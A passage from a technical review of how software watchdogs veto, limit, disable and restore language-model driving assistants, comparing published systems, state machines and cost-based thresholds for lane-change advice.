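The veto is also meant to supply training data. When the planner rejects a request, the software stores the model's reasoning as a bad example, alongside a corrected version based on the simulator's exact data. Pal has not yet run this training. If a threshold is wrong, the model would learn the same mistake, and the veto and the model would agree more often without the car being any safer.

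### Advice with conditions attached

In *Steins; Gate Drive* (Qiu and Schotten, 2026), the language model runs in the cloud and takes several seconds to answer, which is too long for a decision about the next second of driving. The system therefore requests a decision from the model early and stores it as a contract that the car's software can revoke.

The software first works out what might follow from each possible action, such as changing lane or slowing down. One version of the future assumes that traffic continues as expected. Others assume that a particular neighbour does something awkward, such as braking hard or rushing up from behind, or add a hazard such as a blocked lane. The model chooses one future from a shortlist, and the choice becomes the contract. For the lane change in the running example, it could look like this (the 12 m and 2 s are sample values from Qiu and Schotten):

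| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Change to the left lane |
| Horizon | 4 seconds |
| Validity condition, which must stay true | The gap ahead is at least 12 m |
| Abort condition, which ends the contract if it becomes true | The time to collision is below 2 s |
| Fallback | Keep the lane |
| Authority | Low, medium or high |

At every step, the software tests whether the contract still holds. It is invalid if

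t > t₀ + h, or d > τ, or a validity condition is false, or an abort condition is true.

Here t is the current time, t₀ the time of issue and h the horizon. The drift score d measures how much worse the scene has become than the model expected, and τ is the maximum drift the contract allows. If any of the four parts is true, the car switches to a fallback action within one step and the software requests a new decision from the model.

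The drift score adds up three kinds of deviation:

d = min{1, w₁ · max(0, g* − g) / max(g*, 1) + w₂ · max(0, T* − T) / max(T*, 1) + w₃ · m}

The expected gap ahead is g* and the actual gap is g. T* and T are the expected and actual times to collision, m is 1 if the car is in the wrong lane and 0 otherwise, and the w's are fixed weights. Suppose the model predicts a time to collision of 12 seconds and the actual time is 6. The actual time is half the expected time, so the second term contributes half of its weight. A scene that turns out better than expected adds nothing.

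The authority level only changes τ. The software tolerates more drift before discarding advice with more authority. But the four parts of the rule are joined by "or", so no value of τ can cancel an abort condition that has become true. Qiu and Schotten also let the software override the contract at any authority level when it detects a safety violation. The same principle would suit a watchdog for driving advice, which could be more tolerant of small changes in the scene when the assistant is reliable, without ever reducing the safety distance.

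The weak point is that the language model sets the conditions when it fills in the contract template, and the parser checks only that each condition is well formed. The parser would therefore accept a minimum gap ahead of 1 m as readily as one of 12 m. The conditions can also refer only to the gap ahead, the time to collision and the drift score, and not to the gap behind, which matters most in the running example.

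Qiu and Schotten tested the system on a simulated three-lane highway with 20 other vehicles. They ran each setting from ten starting situations for 20 one-second steps. Their main measure is the effective lag, which is the time the model calls take minus the horizon. A positive lag means the contract runs out before the next decision is ready. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 mini. Its third column adds the horizon back to the lag to give the time the calls took.

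| Horizon | Effective lag | Time for the model calls | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | +3.07 s | 4.07 s | 73.4 km/h |
| 2 s | +1.97 s | 3.97 s | 70.2 km/h |
| 4 s | −0.01 s | 3.99 s | 68.7 km/h |
| 8 s | −3.98 s | 4.02 s | 67.1 km/h |
| 12 s | −7.79 s | 4.21 s | 50.0 km/h |

The calls took about four seconds at every horizon, so the lag fell from +3.07 s to −0.01 s only because the formula subtracts a longer horizon. The test does show that a four-second contract is long enough to cover this model's response time. The car drove more slowly with longer contracts, especially at 12 seconds, which Qiu and Schotten attribute to outdated decisions that made it cautious.

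Qiu and Schotten varied the horizon, the drift threshold and two features of the shortlist. None of the 20 settings produced a collision, even when they switched the drift threshold off, so the test cannot rank the settings for safety. They conclude that the validity and abort conditions, together with the fallback, provide the safety. But five language models that chose each action directly, without a contract, also had no collisions in the same traffic, which was probably too easy to show a difference. Ten runs without a collision are also compatible with a true collision-free rate of only 72%, the lower end of the 95% interval. Qiu and Schotten claim no safety advantage over direct control.

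### Speaking, warning and acting

Patronus and the contracts both take authority away from the assistant. In a driver-assistance system, the levels can also shift more control from the driver to the software as the danger grows.

Nadiri, Cina and Rad (2026), in *DriveMCP*, describe an assistant that does some of each. A vision-language model reads the road signs, and three separate services supply the traffic rules, the likely grip and the condition of the car. From these the assistant forms a recommendation, such as slowing to 60 km/h. An arbiter then decides whether to speak, which means advising the driver, or to act, which means intervening in the driving. It starts from a risk score:

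r = 0.6 · max(0, (2.5 − TTC) / 2.5) + 0.3 · s + 0.1 · h

TTC is the time to collision with the vehicle ahead in seconds. The value of s is 1 if the car is closer than a simplified RSS distance and 0 otherwise, while h runs from 0 to 1 and rises with faults such as a failure of the anti-lock brakes. The arbiter then compares the value of each response:

U_act = r − 0.4 − 0.2

U_speak = 0.6r − 0.05

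The 0.4 penalizes intervening, the 0.2 penalizes mistaken interventions, and the 0.05 penalizes tiring the driver with messages. The arbiter acts only if s is 1 and U_act exceeds U_speak by more than 0.2. Otherwise it speaks.

With these numbers the arbiter could never act, because even at the maximum risk score, r = 1, the value of acting is 0.4 and the value of speaking is 0.55. Yet Nadiri and colleagues report 1.8 interventions per 10 km at this setting in one of their simulated scenarios. They also classify 8% of the interventions as false positives, meaning there was no RSS violation, although the rule forbids intervening without one. The software they tested must therefore have differed from the published rule.

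That makes their other results hard to interpret. Raising the required margin from 0 to 0.4 reduced interventions from 3.2 to 0.9 per 10 km, and reduced the time to collision at first escalation from 2.3 to 1.9 seconds. One would expect a stricter threshold to produce fewer and later interventions. Compared with a version that had the same services but no arbiter, the full system committed about 0.1 fewer traffic violations per 10 km, which is no more than the variation between runs. It also escalated 0.2 seconds closer to collision in all three scenarios.

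The arbiter restricts the assistant, because the version without it can send limited requests to the controls unchecked. It also determines when the software may intervene while the driver is in control. If one of the services does not answer in time, the system downgrades to giving only cautious advice. If the road is too slippery for the legal speed, the driver hears both the legal limit and a lower recommended speed.

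In *Agentic Driving Coach* (Prahlad, Fan and Kim, 2026), all the grading is directed at the driver. A language model monitors a simulated learner and issues one of three signals. NONE triggers no intervention. WARNING triggers an instruction, at most once a second to avoid overwhelming the driver. ACTUATE sends a command to the car, much as a driving instructor would use a second brake pedal.

The language model chooses the signal itself, using thresholds written into its prompt. For a stop sign, the prompt requires ACTUATE at 25 m or less if the car is moving faster than 2.5 m/s, and WARNING between 50 and 60 m if the speed is outside the range of 8 to 10 m/s. No rule covers the distances between 25 and 50 m, so the correct signal there is NONE at any speed. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these thresholds without error, but the smallest of the three models tested, a Llama 3 model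 with one billion parameters, gave the wrong instructions and commands, and the car failed to stop at the sign. The versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters got the driver to stop.

The only independent check is a timer. If the model misses its deadline, the system switches to a fixed fallback, such as emergency braking or pulling over. Prahlad and colleagues set each model's deadline to its slowest response time in 300 trial runs. These deadlines ranged from 186 milliseconds for the smallest model to 613 for the largest, and some answers in the driving tests were still late. Like the original watchdog timers, this one detects late answers but not wrong ones, and the smallest of the three models was both the fastest and the most dangerous.

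If the assistant picks its own level of intervention, the grading does not work as a veto. A watchdog in this car would have to check the ACTUATE command separately, for example by confirming that there is a stop sign and that no one is close behind.

### Trying another plan before braking

The three-stage system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) supervises an existing driving model without retraining it. Its graded responses differ in what replaces a rejected plan.

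The first stage is admission. The driving model proposes several paths, and a rule-based checker scores each one:

score = C · D · P · (5T + 5E + 2L) / 12

C is 0 if the path leads to a collision within the period checked. D is 1 on a driving lane, 0.5 on the hard shoulder and 0 off the road. P is 0 if the time to collision with a pedestrian is too short. These three multiply the rest, so a zero in any of them makes the score 0 and blocks the path. T measures whether the time to collision is adequate, E measures progress along the route, and L measures how near the path stays to the centre of a lane. Each of these is at most 1. The checker admits a path that scores at least 0.43, and the best admitted path goes to the controls.

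T, E and L can compensate for one another, so a path can be admitted even if it fails one of the checks. For example, a path whose time to collision with another car is too short has T = 0 but can still score 7/12 (0.58), which meets the threshold.

If the checker rejects every path, the system moves to the second stage, recovery. A language model receives images from the front camera and the reasons for the rejection, then picks from a library of 15 manoeuvres, including waiting, creeping forward, reversing and passing an obstacle in the next lane. The software tries different distances and speeds for the chosen manoeuvre, and the checker tests the resulting paths by the same standard. If they all fail, the model can try again with the new reasons, up to three attempts in total. If nothing passes, the third stage is braking, which does not have to pass the admission test.

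The main test used 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards such as animals on the road or a construction site. The table shows the results as parts were added to SparseDriveV2, a driving model. A route counts as successful only if the car finishes it in time without a collision or other serious violation.

| Version | Collisions per route | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
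| With admission, and braking if no path passes | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better detection of the surroundings as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery before braking as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |

A plain veto with a braking fallback prevented nearly four-fifths of collisions, but fewer routes succeeded because a car that only rejects plans can get stuck. Better detection reduced collisions further and let more routes succeed, since the checker missed fewer real hazards and vetoed fewer plans over false ones, which had caused needless braking.

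Recovery raised the success rate further but nearly tripled the collisions compared with braking, because the car now drove around obstacles instead of waiting behind them. The success rate counts crashes and timeouts equally as failures, so it can't show whether recovery is an improvement over braking. That depends on how bad a collision is compared with a delay.

Having more options did not help by itself. When the software picked recovery manoeuvres at random, there were 0.210 collisions per route and the route success rate was 73.0%, both worse than with plain braking.

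Another problem is that the simulator stopped while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A real car at 30 m/s would travel 126 m in that time. The results therefore show how good the chosen manoeuvres were, but not whether a car would recover in time on a real road.

### Whether slowing or stopping is the safe default

Several of these systems treat braking as the safe choice. Patronus approves it without evidence, the driving coach can brake when its model is late, and *AutoAgent0* brakes when nothing else passes. The *AutoAgent0* results give this some support. The version with good detection and braking as its only fallback had the fewest collisions in the table. In a smaller test on 34 routes, the full system had no collisions with a very strict admission threshold, but 12 routes ended in a timeout, compared with two at the normal threshold.

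A stuck car becomes an obstacle on a real road, whereas in a simulator it only loses time. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines the minimal risk condition, the stable stopped state an automated car enters when it cannot continue its trip. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe, and the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping in the lane is less critical on urban and rural roads because the difference in speed from other traffic is smaller. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) adds that a manoeuvre chosen without analysing the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", and that even a proper one can leave unacceptable risk.

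In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) analysed publicly documented real-world incidents in which automated vehicles slowed or stopped as a fallback. Some vehicles obstructed traffic or emergency services, and others created access problems for passengers and pedestrians. These incidents show that stopping can cause harm, but not how often it prevents a crash. A Level 2 driver could also drive on, which passengers in a driverless car usually cannot do.

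Braking can make a situation worse, as in the running example. Suppose the car has started to move into the left lane when the watchdog changes its answer to a block. If the car keeps its speed, the 60 m gap to the rear car closes in 12 seconds, as before. If it brakes at 3 m/s², the gap closes in 4.9 seconds. If it accelerates gently, at 1 m/s², it matches the rear car's speed after five seconds and the gap never falls below 47.5 m.

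Pal's veto rules would allow the braking but block the acceleration, because the rear car is more than 30 m away and not closing at more than 5 m/s. The lower speed for lane changes would have a similar effect. At 70% of 30 m/s, the car would travel at 21 m/s and the rear car would close at 14 m/s instead of 5. Pal chose these values for a simulated car that cruises through a town at 8.3 m/s, so they fit a motorway badly. But the example is still a reason not to approve all braking as low risk, as the planned version would, because the risk of an action depends on the traffic around it.

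Pal accepts that a stop is not always the least harmful choice and plans to replace it. If no option is acceptable, the planner would first compare the most important rule that each option breaks. Protecting life ranks highest, followed by avoiding collisions, protecting pedestrians and emergency vehicles, obeying traffic law, making progress and comfort. It would then compare how hard the car has to brake:

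a = v² / (2d)

Here v is the car's speed and d is the distance to the nearest obstacle on the chosen path. At 30 m/s, stopping for an obstacle 100 m ahead requires braking at 4.5 m/s², which most cars can manage. If the obstacle is 50 m ahead, it requires 9 m/s². The RSS example assumes 8 m/s² for an emergency stop, so if that were the car's limit, the planner would rule that option out. This is better than stopping by default, but the braking formula still doesn't account for the traffic behind.

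Choosing a default is often easier for advice than for automated driving, because blocking a proposal does not require the car to brake. Braking is needed only if the present course is dangerous, and then it should not wait for the assistant. The choice becomes difficult once a manoeuvre is under way.

### Choosing a response for the lane change

Nobody has tested the five systems on the running example, but their published rules suggest what each would do if the rear car really is travelling at 35 m/s. The table also shows how differently they use grades.

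| System | What the grades change | Likely response to the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Pal | The evidence that the assistant needs | Would offer it at 70% of the planned speed, since the menu check uses only the present positions of obstacles near the path |
| Qiu and Schotten | How much change in the scene the advice survives | With the sample abort condition, could keep the advice until the rear car is 10 m away |
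| Nadiri and colleagues | Whether the system advises or intervenes | Would speak, because the arbiter's risk score covers only the vehicle ahead |
| Prahlad and colleagues | How far the coach intervenes against the driver | Would not check the proposal, because the coach judges the driver |
| *AutoAgent0* | What replaces a rejected plan | Would probably admit it, because the gap is still 40 m at the end of a four-second plan |

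The first row describes the intended design. In the current build, a faulty width check normally removes lane changes from Pal's menu.

None of the five applies a test written for a car approaching from behind in the target lane. A watchdog for lane-change advice would need to add one, such as the UN distance, and could then use the six-step scale as follows.

If radar and camera both measure 35 m/s and the advice is fresh, the proposal meets the UN distance and can pass. The watchdog could also return the proposal to the assistant with the reason that the rear car would have to slow down, as *AutoAgent0* does with rejected manoeuvres. It could then accept a faster version if the speed limit and traffic allow.

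A limit works well for quantities, such as a proposed speed of 140 km/h that the watchdog reduces to 120. For a lane change, the only useful limit applies before the car reaches the lane marking. The car may signal, but it has to wait for another check before it crosses.

A downgrade makes sense when the sensors disagree. If the camera measures an approaching car at 35 m/s and the radar measures it at 40 m/s, the lane change passes the UN test on one reading and narrowly fails it on the other. A Level 2 driver can look in the mirror, so the message should state only what both readings support, that a faster car is approaching. "Change lanes if it is safe" would be a poor downgrade because it keeps the recommendation and leaves the driver to resolve the doubt. At Level 3, the watchdog should withhold the proposal instead.

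The watchdog should also withhold the proposal if both sensors measure the rear car's speed at 40 m/s or if the advice is past its validity horizon. The driver's car then stays behind the lorry at a safe distance. At 40 m/s, the rear car draws level after six seconds, and once it has passed, the assistant can propose the lane change again. A false veto on the slower car would delay the driver about twice as long.

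## Switching off part of the assistant and restoring it

### From single vetoes to a lasting restriction

In *AutoAgent0*, a veto has no lasting effect. When a recovery manoeuvre ends, the software scores the driving model's next paths and returns control to the model as soon as one passes. This works if the rejected plan was an isolated mistake, but it is risky if the model has developed a fault, because no watchdog catches every unsafe plan.

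In the earlier example of independent errors, the assistant and the watchdog fail together once in 100,000 lane changes. If a dirty camera raises the assistant's error rate from one in 1,000 to one in five, they fail together once in 500. The watchdog works as well as before, but an error is now 200 times as likely to reach the driver. A run of vetoes is therefore also a reason to distrust the proposals that pass.

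What to switch off and how to restore it also depend on the reasons for the vetoes. If advice keeps expiring before it arrives, the connection is probably slow. Lane-change advice should then stop, but reminders to charge the car can continue. If the vetoes all involve a car that only one sensor detects, the watchdog's own sensor may be faulty. Lane-change advice should still stop, because nothing can check it, but repairing the assistant would not help. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) similarly concludes that Level 4 vehicles need more states than "working" and "not working", because different faults call for different remaining capabilities.

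A single failure sometimes justifies restricting the assistant immediately. One example is a command that reaches the controls without passing through the watchdog, because the next command may do the same. Another is a command to switch off the headlights in the dark, as in the Z20.

### What to switch off

A watchdog can restrict one function and leave the rest alone, for example by stopping lane-change proposals while speed advice continues. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (2026) describes software that lets race control withdraw permission to overtake or lower the maximum speed while the car keeps driving itself. Restricting one function helps less if the functions share a fault. If one language model produces both kinds of advice from the same wrong speed reading, switching off lane-change proposals leaves the error in the speed advice.

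The watchdog can also reduce the assistant's authority, so that it may speak but not act. The interface to the controls then rejects the assistant's requests, while the loudspeaker and display stay connected.

A third option is to restrict the assistant only in certain driving conditions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* reviews proposals for a restricted operational design domain, in which a degraded vehicle may still drive in some of the conditions it was built for. It also covers very small domains for particular situations, such as driving more slowly on an icy road. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to stop lane-change advice only in heavy rain. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a collection of reusable designs, includes a built-in guard that lets an AI component run only under predefined conditions.

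Restrictions also differ in how long they last, which should depend on the cause. Glare from a low sun passes within the hour, but a software fault remains until someone fixes it. A time limit can apply to a permission instead of a restriction. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a watchdog lets a visual perception component run for only five minutes, on bridges built for automated vehicles.

Any limit the watchdog sets has to be definite. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, requires an explicit boundary for what a degraded system may do. The limit could be "no lane changes above 80 km/h", for example, but not "be more careful when changing lanes".

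### A state machine with four states

A simple design needs only four states. In full service, every function is available. In the restricted state, the function with the most vetoes is off. In the information-only state, the assistant may report facts, such as a car approaching on the left, but may not recommend or request anything. In the last state, the assistant is off.

The watchdog moves between these states according to a score. A plain count of vetoes would eventually switch off any assistant on a long enough journey, so old vetoes should count for less than new ones. One way to do this is:

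S = S₀ · 2^(−t/10) + w

S₀ is the score after the previous veto and t is the time since then in minutes, so the score halves every ten minutes. The weight w is 1 for an ordinary withheld proposal and 2 for one that would have put someone in immediate danger. These numbers and those in the next two tables are illustrative and untested.

| Change of state | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Full service to restricted | The score reaches 3 |
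| Full service or restricted to information only | The score reaches 4 |
| Any state to off | A command bypasses the watchdog, or the watchdog stops responding |
| Information only to restricted | The score falls to 2 and the sensors pass their tests |
| Restricted to full service | The score falls to 1, the sensors pass their tests and the disabled function's last five background proposals were safe |
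| Off to information only | A repair or software update, followed by a restart while parked |

A crashed watchdog cannot send a command to switch off the assistant, so the interface to the controls has to close by itself when the watchdog's regular signal stops.

While a function is off, its score falls as time passes, whether or not the function has recovered. The assistant therefore keeps making proposals in the background, which only the watchdog receives. Each proposal that fails raises the score.

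The gap between the score that imposes a restriction and the score that lifts it provides the hysteresis. The following sequence shows its effect.

| Minute | Event | Score | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The watchdog withholds a lane change | 1.0 | Full service |
| 2 | It withholds a second | 1.9 | Full service |
| 4 | It withholds a third | 2.6 | Full service |
| 5 | It withholds a fourth | 3.5 | Restricted: lane-change proposals stop |
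| 9 | It withholds a dangerous speed proposal | 4.6 | Information only |
| 22 | No further vetoes, and the sensors pass | 1.9 | Restricted: speed advice returns |
| 32 | Only three background lane changes so far, all safe | 0.9 | Restricted |
| 37 | The fifth safe background lane change | 0.7 | Full service |

Without hysteresis, lane-change proposals would have returned at about minute 7, when the score fell below 3. The driver would have received them for two minutes before the speed error showed that the problem was wider.

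The software that changes the state can also contain errors. *Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a failure in which the driver software for the satellite positioning and motion sensors crashed, and the car could no longer work out where it was. The state machine ran every 20 milliseconds, but a programming error made it take two cycles to reach the state that triggers an emergency stop. A car at 30 m/s would travel 1.2 m during those two cycles. The delay was short, but because such errors can occur, engineers have to test the state machine as thoroughly as the functions it controls.

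### The dependability cage

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany have built a monitor, called a dependability cage, that withdraws autonomy from a vehicle and lets a person restore it in steps. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes it for a self-driving parcel van. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) explains in more detail how control passes between the van and a remote operator. The van is meant to drive with nobody inside, so the operator has some of a driver's responsibilities.

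The cage uses the van's speed and steering angle to calculate a safe zone that must be free of obstacles. If the number of lidar points inside the zone exceeds a threshold, the cage registers an obstacle. The safety requirement behind this check covers only collisions with static obstacles. The cage also measures the sharpness of the camera image, which drops when leaves cover the lens or the light is poor.

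The van has five driving modes:

| Mode | Who is responsible | Who can select it |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The driving system | The operator |
| Limited autonomous, with a lower speed and a smaller safe zone | The driving system and the operator | The operator |
| Remote manual | The operator | The operator |
| Manual in the van | A driver on board | The operator |
| Emergency stop | The operator | The cage or the operator |

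The cage can only trigger an emergency stop. The operator does the grading afterwards, by looking at the live sensor data and deciding how much autonomy to restore. Aniculaesei and colleagues treat every violation as critical and leave less serious failures to future research.

They give three examples. In the first, a rubbish bin narrows the road and the van stops. The operator selects limited mode, and the van creeps past. It then requests a return to full autonomy, which the operator has to confirm. In the second, someone is playing with a ball in the road, so the operator waits until the road is clear and then restores full autonomy directly. In the third, leaves cover the camera. The operator asks the postman to remove them and checks the image before letting the van continue.

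In the first example, the operator relaxes the check that stopped the van so that the van can get past the bin. The lower speed partly justifies this, because a slower van needs less room to brake, but safety now also depends on the operator's attention.

The researchers modelled the rules for changing modes as a state machine and used a tool to generate the program code from it. Another tool can search all the state machine's possible states for violations of a stated requirement. The resulting guarantee assumes that delays between the sensors, the van and the operator are negligible, and it does not cover whether the lidar detects an obstacle.

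In the laboratory, the researchers used a one-eighth-scale model car on a track of black mats. The cage triggered an emergency stop when it detected an obstacle or a blocked camera, and the operator restored autonomy afterwards. They then tested a full-size electric vehicle called PLUTO on a track in Braunschweig. Its lidar produced false points outdoors, so they filtered the data and adjusted the safe zone. PLUTO could then drive several laps without an unnecessary stop. The cage also detected a translucent bag over the camera.

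The two papers describe the obstacle test differently. The 2023 paper gives speeds of about 5 to 20 km/h and reports that PLUTO came to a full stop at least 1 m before the obstacle. The 2025 article gives 5 to 20 m/s (18 to 72 km/h) and reports that the system requested the emergency stop 1 m before impact. The 2023 version is much more plausible, because a car cannot stop within 1 m at the speeds in the 2025 article. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs about 1.6 m to stop from 5 m/s and 25 m from 20 m/s.

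These tests show that the arrangement can work at low speed in staged situations. Both papers call their evaluation qualitative, and neither reports how often the cage missed an obstacle or how quickly the operator responded. The researchers ran only parts of the delivery scenario on the test track. They want the cage to skip the emergency stop in some cases and request limited mode directly, which would give it more than one level of response and let the van steer round an obstacle while the operator watches.

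In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) applied partial disabling to the car's perception software. Several AI models interpret the surroundings, and a voting mechanism excludes any model that disagrees with the majority. If a second monitor detects something unlike the training data, the car switches to a simpler, non-AI method that finds obstacles by their shape.

The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In one test, they fixed a poster of a car to a box. The camera model identified it as a truck, the lidar model did not identify a vehicle, and the ID.3 made an emergency stop. With only two models there was no majority, so voting could not determine which one to exclude. In the other test, a person lay on the road, and the monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and stopped the car. After the researchers retrained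 the perception model on the recorded data, the same scene no longer triggered a stop. This shows that the model had learned that scene, but not that it would recognise other people lying in the road. The researchers had not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler method, the part most relevant to partial disabling.

### An earlier scheme based on predictions

The cage reacts once something has entered the safe zone or blocked the camera. An earlier scheme tried to act sooner. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, proposed warnings for Level 3 and Level 4 cars based on the probability that the car will soon leave its operational design domain. The car issues a standard warning if

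P(outside the domain k steps ahead) > warn

and a critical one if the probability exceeds a higher threshold, crit. With ten steps of half a second, for example, the forecast looks five seconds ahead. The car also estimates whether the driver is distracted or sleepy, using signs such as blinking, and issues two levels of warning about that as well.

After a critical warning about the domain, the car compares how well it and the driver would probably do over the next few steps. If the driver would do better, it prompts the driver to take over. Otherwise it enters an emergency mode and stops in a safe place.

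The researchers tested a simplified version on a simulated single-lane road with rocks and puddles. If the probability that the driver was distracted exceeded 0.9, the car kept control and raised an alarm. Between 0.5 and 0.9, it issued a warning but still handed over control. It took control back after ten cells of road, or sooner if the probability rose above 0.75.

In 1,000 simulated journeys, every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. This result follows from how the researchers set up the simulation, although they attribute the crashes to human error. The automated mode detected rocks three cells ahead, never travelled more than three cells per step and could stop at once. A distracted driver saw rocks only two cells ahead, could travel four cells per step and reacted one step late.

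Crashes and skids fell substantially in the experiment when the researchers changed the thresholds so that the car was slower to raise an alarm about the road and quicker to take control back from a distracted driver. A restriction that gives the driver more to do can therefore add to the danger if the driver is not paying attention. This also applies to the information-only state, because the driver has to make decisions that the assistant had been helping with.

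### When the restriction itself is a hazard

A driver may not notice that a function has been switched off. Researchers use the term mode confusion for misjudging what the automation is currently doing. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that have adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17.1% wrongly believed their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping. Every car in the survey had both functions, so the survey could not detect the more dangerous mistake after a partial disabling, which is relying on a function the car does not have. But if many owners do not know what their car permanently includes, they will probably also find it hard to keep track of functions that come and go.

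More direct evidence comes from cars whose automation switched on or off. In *Adaptive automation*, control passed automatically between the driver and the driving system, and a bar on the dashboard showed which had it. Drivers who were changing a CD found it difficult to tell which was in control. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes a Tesla driver who thought Autopilot was on until the experimenter asked for it to be turned back on.

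One remedy is better feedback. *Multimodal interface and reliability displays* includes among its goals for car interfaces that drivers know which functions are active and are seldom surprised by the automation. A new symbol may not achieve this, since *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the American research organisation the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that drivers do not always understand such displays. An assistant that already talks could announce that lane-change advice is off, which would also reach a driver who is not looking at the dashboard. Mohammad and colleagues found that owners who were both right and confident about their car's functions often mentioned clear feedback in the car, earlier use or an explanation from the dealer. They recommend more visible status displays and a guided first use, but note that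 both still need testing.

Another remedy is to have fewer modes. Mohammad and colleagues consider strict industry-wide limits impractical because rules and designs vary too much. A single manufacturer can still limit the combinations in its own cars. Five functions that the watchdog can switch on and off independently produce 32 combinations, which no driver will remember. The four-state design avoids some of these combinations by switching off only one function before it moves to information only.

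Drivers used to systems that switch off when the driver steers are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). A watchdog that disables a function after every small correction might therefore discourage drivers from making corrections.

A function can also become unavailable halfway through a manoeuvre, when braking at once can make matters worse, as in the running example. The simplest remedy is to apply a restriction from the next proposal onwards and let the current manoeuvre finish unless it has become dangerous. *AutoAgent0* does something similar during recovery. Separate safety checks can interrupt a manoeuvre if a hazard appears, but the software does not consider the driving model's own proposals again until the manoeuvre ends.

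If the manoeuvre cannot continue, the car needs a fallback it has already planned. The racing software has three emergency responses. In the mildest, the car slows to a stop while it keeps updating its path. In the next, it follows the last safe emergency path it calculated and stops as fast as possible. If it can no longer drive itself safely, it applies all the brakes and sets the steering straight. A road car could likewise store a path back to its own lane before it starts a lane change. These designs show how to keep the car under control, but not how a driver reacts when an assistant withdraws its advice partway through a lane change.

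The third hazard is an automatic reset that restores a faulty function. If a restart sets the score back to zero, a driver could bring back the function by switching the car off and on, so the car has to save the score and the state. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (2025) describes a stricter rule for small computers. When a task violates the rules, the system revokes it and reinstates it only after a successful software update. The update reinstates every revoked task, so the rule works only if the update fixes the faults.

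That would be excessive for a leaf on a camera, which takes seconds to remove. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a more flexible rule, under which operation resumes only after the problem has gone and the system has received fresh authority. The rule also limits the number of automatic recovery attempts. In the four-state design, the watchdog could keep a function off for the rest of the journey if that function failed again after being restored.

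The dependability cage never releases its own emergency stop, so a person has to confirm that the problem has gone. This worked in the staged tests, but the researchers did not compare it with an automatic reset. An operator can tell from a camera image that the leaves have gone, but not whether a language model still has the fault that caused its bad advice.

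## Setting the thresholds

Most of the thresholds described so far are first estimates or invented examples. A manufacturer can set them more systematically by assigning a numerical penalty to each kind of mistake and choosing the response with the lowest expected penalty.

### Deriving thresholds from costs

Let p be the probability that a piece of advice is unsafe. Suppose that unsafe advice costs 1,000 units on average if the watchdog passes it, a figure that includes the many cases that end without a crash. Withholding costs 20 units, because the driver loses time behind the lorry. A limit costs 2 units in inconvenience and leaves a fifth of the harm in place. With these illustrative numbers, the expected costs are:

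pass = 1000p

limit = 2 + 200p

withhold = 20

Passing and limiting have the same expected loss when 1000p = 2 + 200p, which gives p = 0.25%. Limiting and withholding have the same expected loss when 2 + 200p = 20, which gives p = 9%. The watchdog should therefore pass advice when p is below 0.25%, limit it when p is between 0.25% and 9%, and withhold it when p is above 9%.

| Probability that the advice is unsafe | Pass | Limit | Withhold | Cheapest response |
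|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.2 | 20 | Pass |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 20 | Limit |
| 5% | 50 | 12 | 20 | Limit |
| 20% | 200 | 42 | 20 | Withhold |

The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the losses. If unsafe advice did ten times as much harm, with or without the limit, both thresholds would fall by a factor of ten, to 0.025% and 0.9%.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, used the same method for a robot that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It comes from three-way decision theory, which adds a middle option to accepting and rejecting. Write s for the cost of a response when the advice is safe and u for its cost when the advice is unsafe. Rewritten for the watchdog, the two thresholds are:

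p₁ = (s_limit − s_pass) / [(s_limit − s_pass) + (u_pass − u_limit)]

p₂ = (s_withhold − s_limit) / [(s_withhold − s_limit) + (u_limit − u_withhold)]

The numbers above give 2/800 and 18/200, the same 0.25% and 9%. Derner's table assigns a penalty of 20 to executing an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is unsafe is below 5.3%, refuses it above 60% and asks in between. The middle range is wide because the penalty for asking is low for a household robot, though it would be higher for a car travelling at 30 m/s.

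Derner tested the method on written instructions with three small language models. The method executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household tasks its average penalty was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler approaches. In other settings its penalty was significantly lower in about half of the comparisons and never significantly higher. Derner calculated the penalties from the same table the method uses to minimise them, which gives it an advantage over approaches that never used the table.

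One of those approaches did put the costs in the model's prompt, and it also did worse on household tasks. Earlier studies that Derner reviews found that language models respond weakly to stated penalties, although models that reason at length respond better. The watchdog should therefore do this calculation itself.

### When a middle step earns its place

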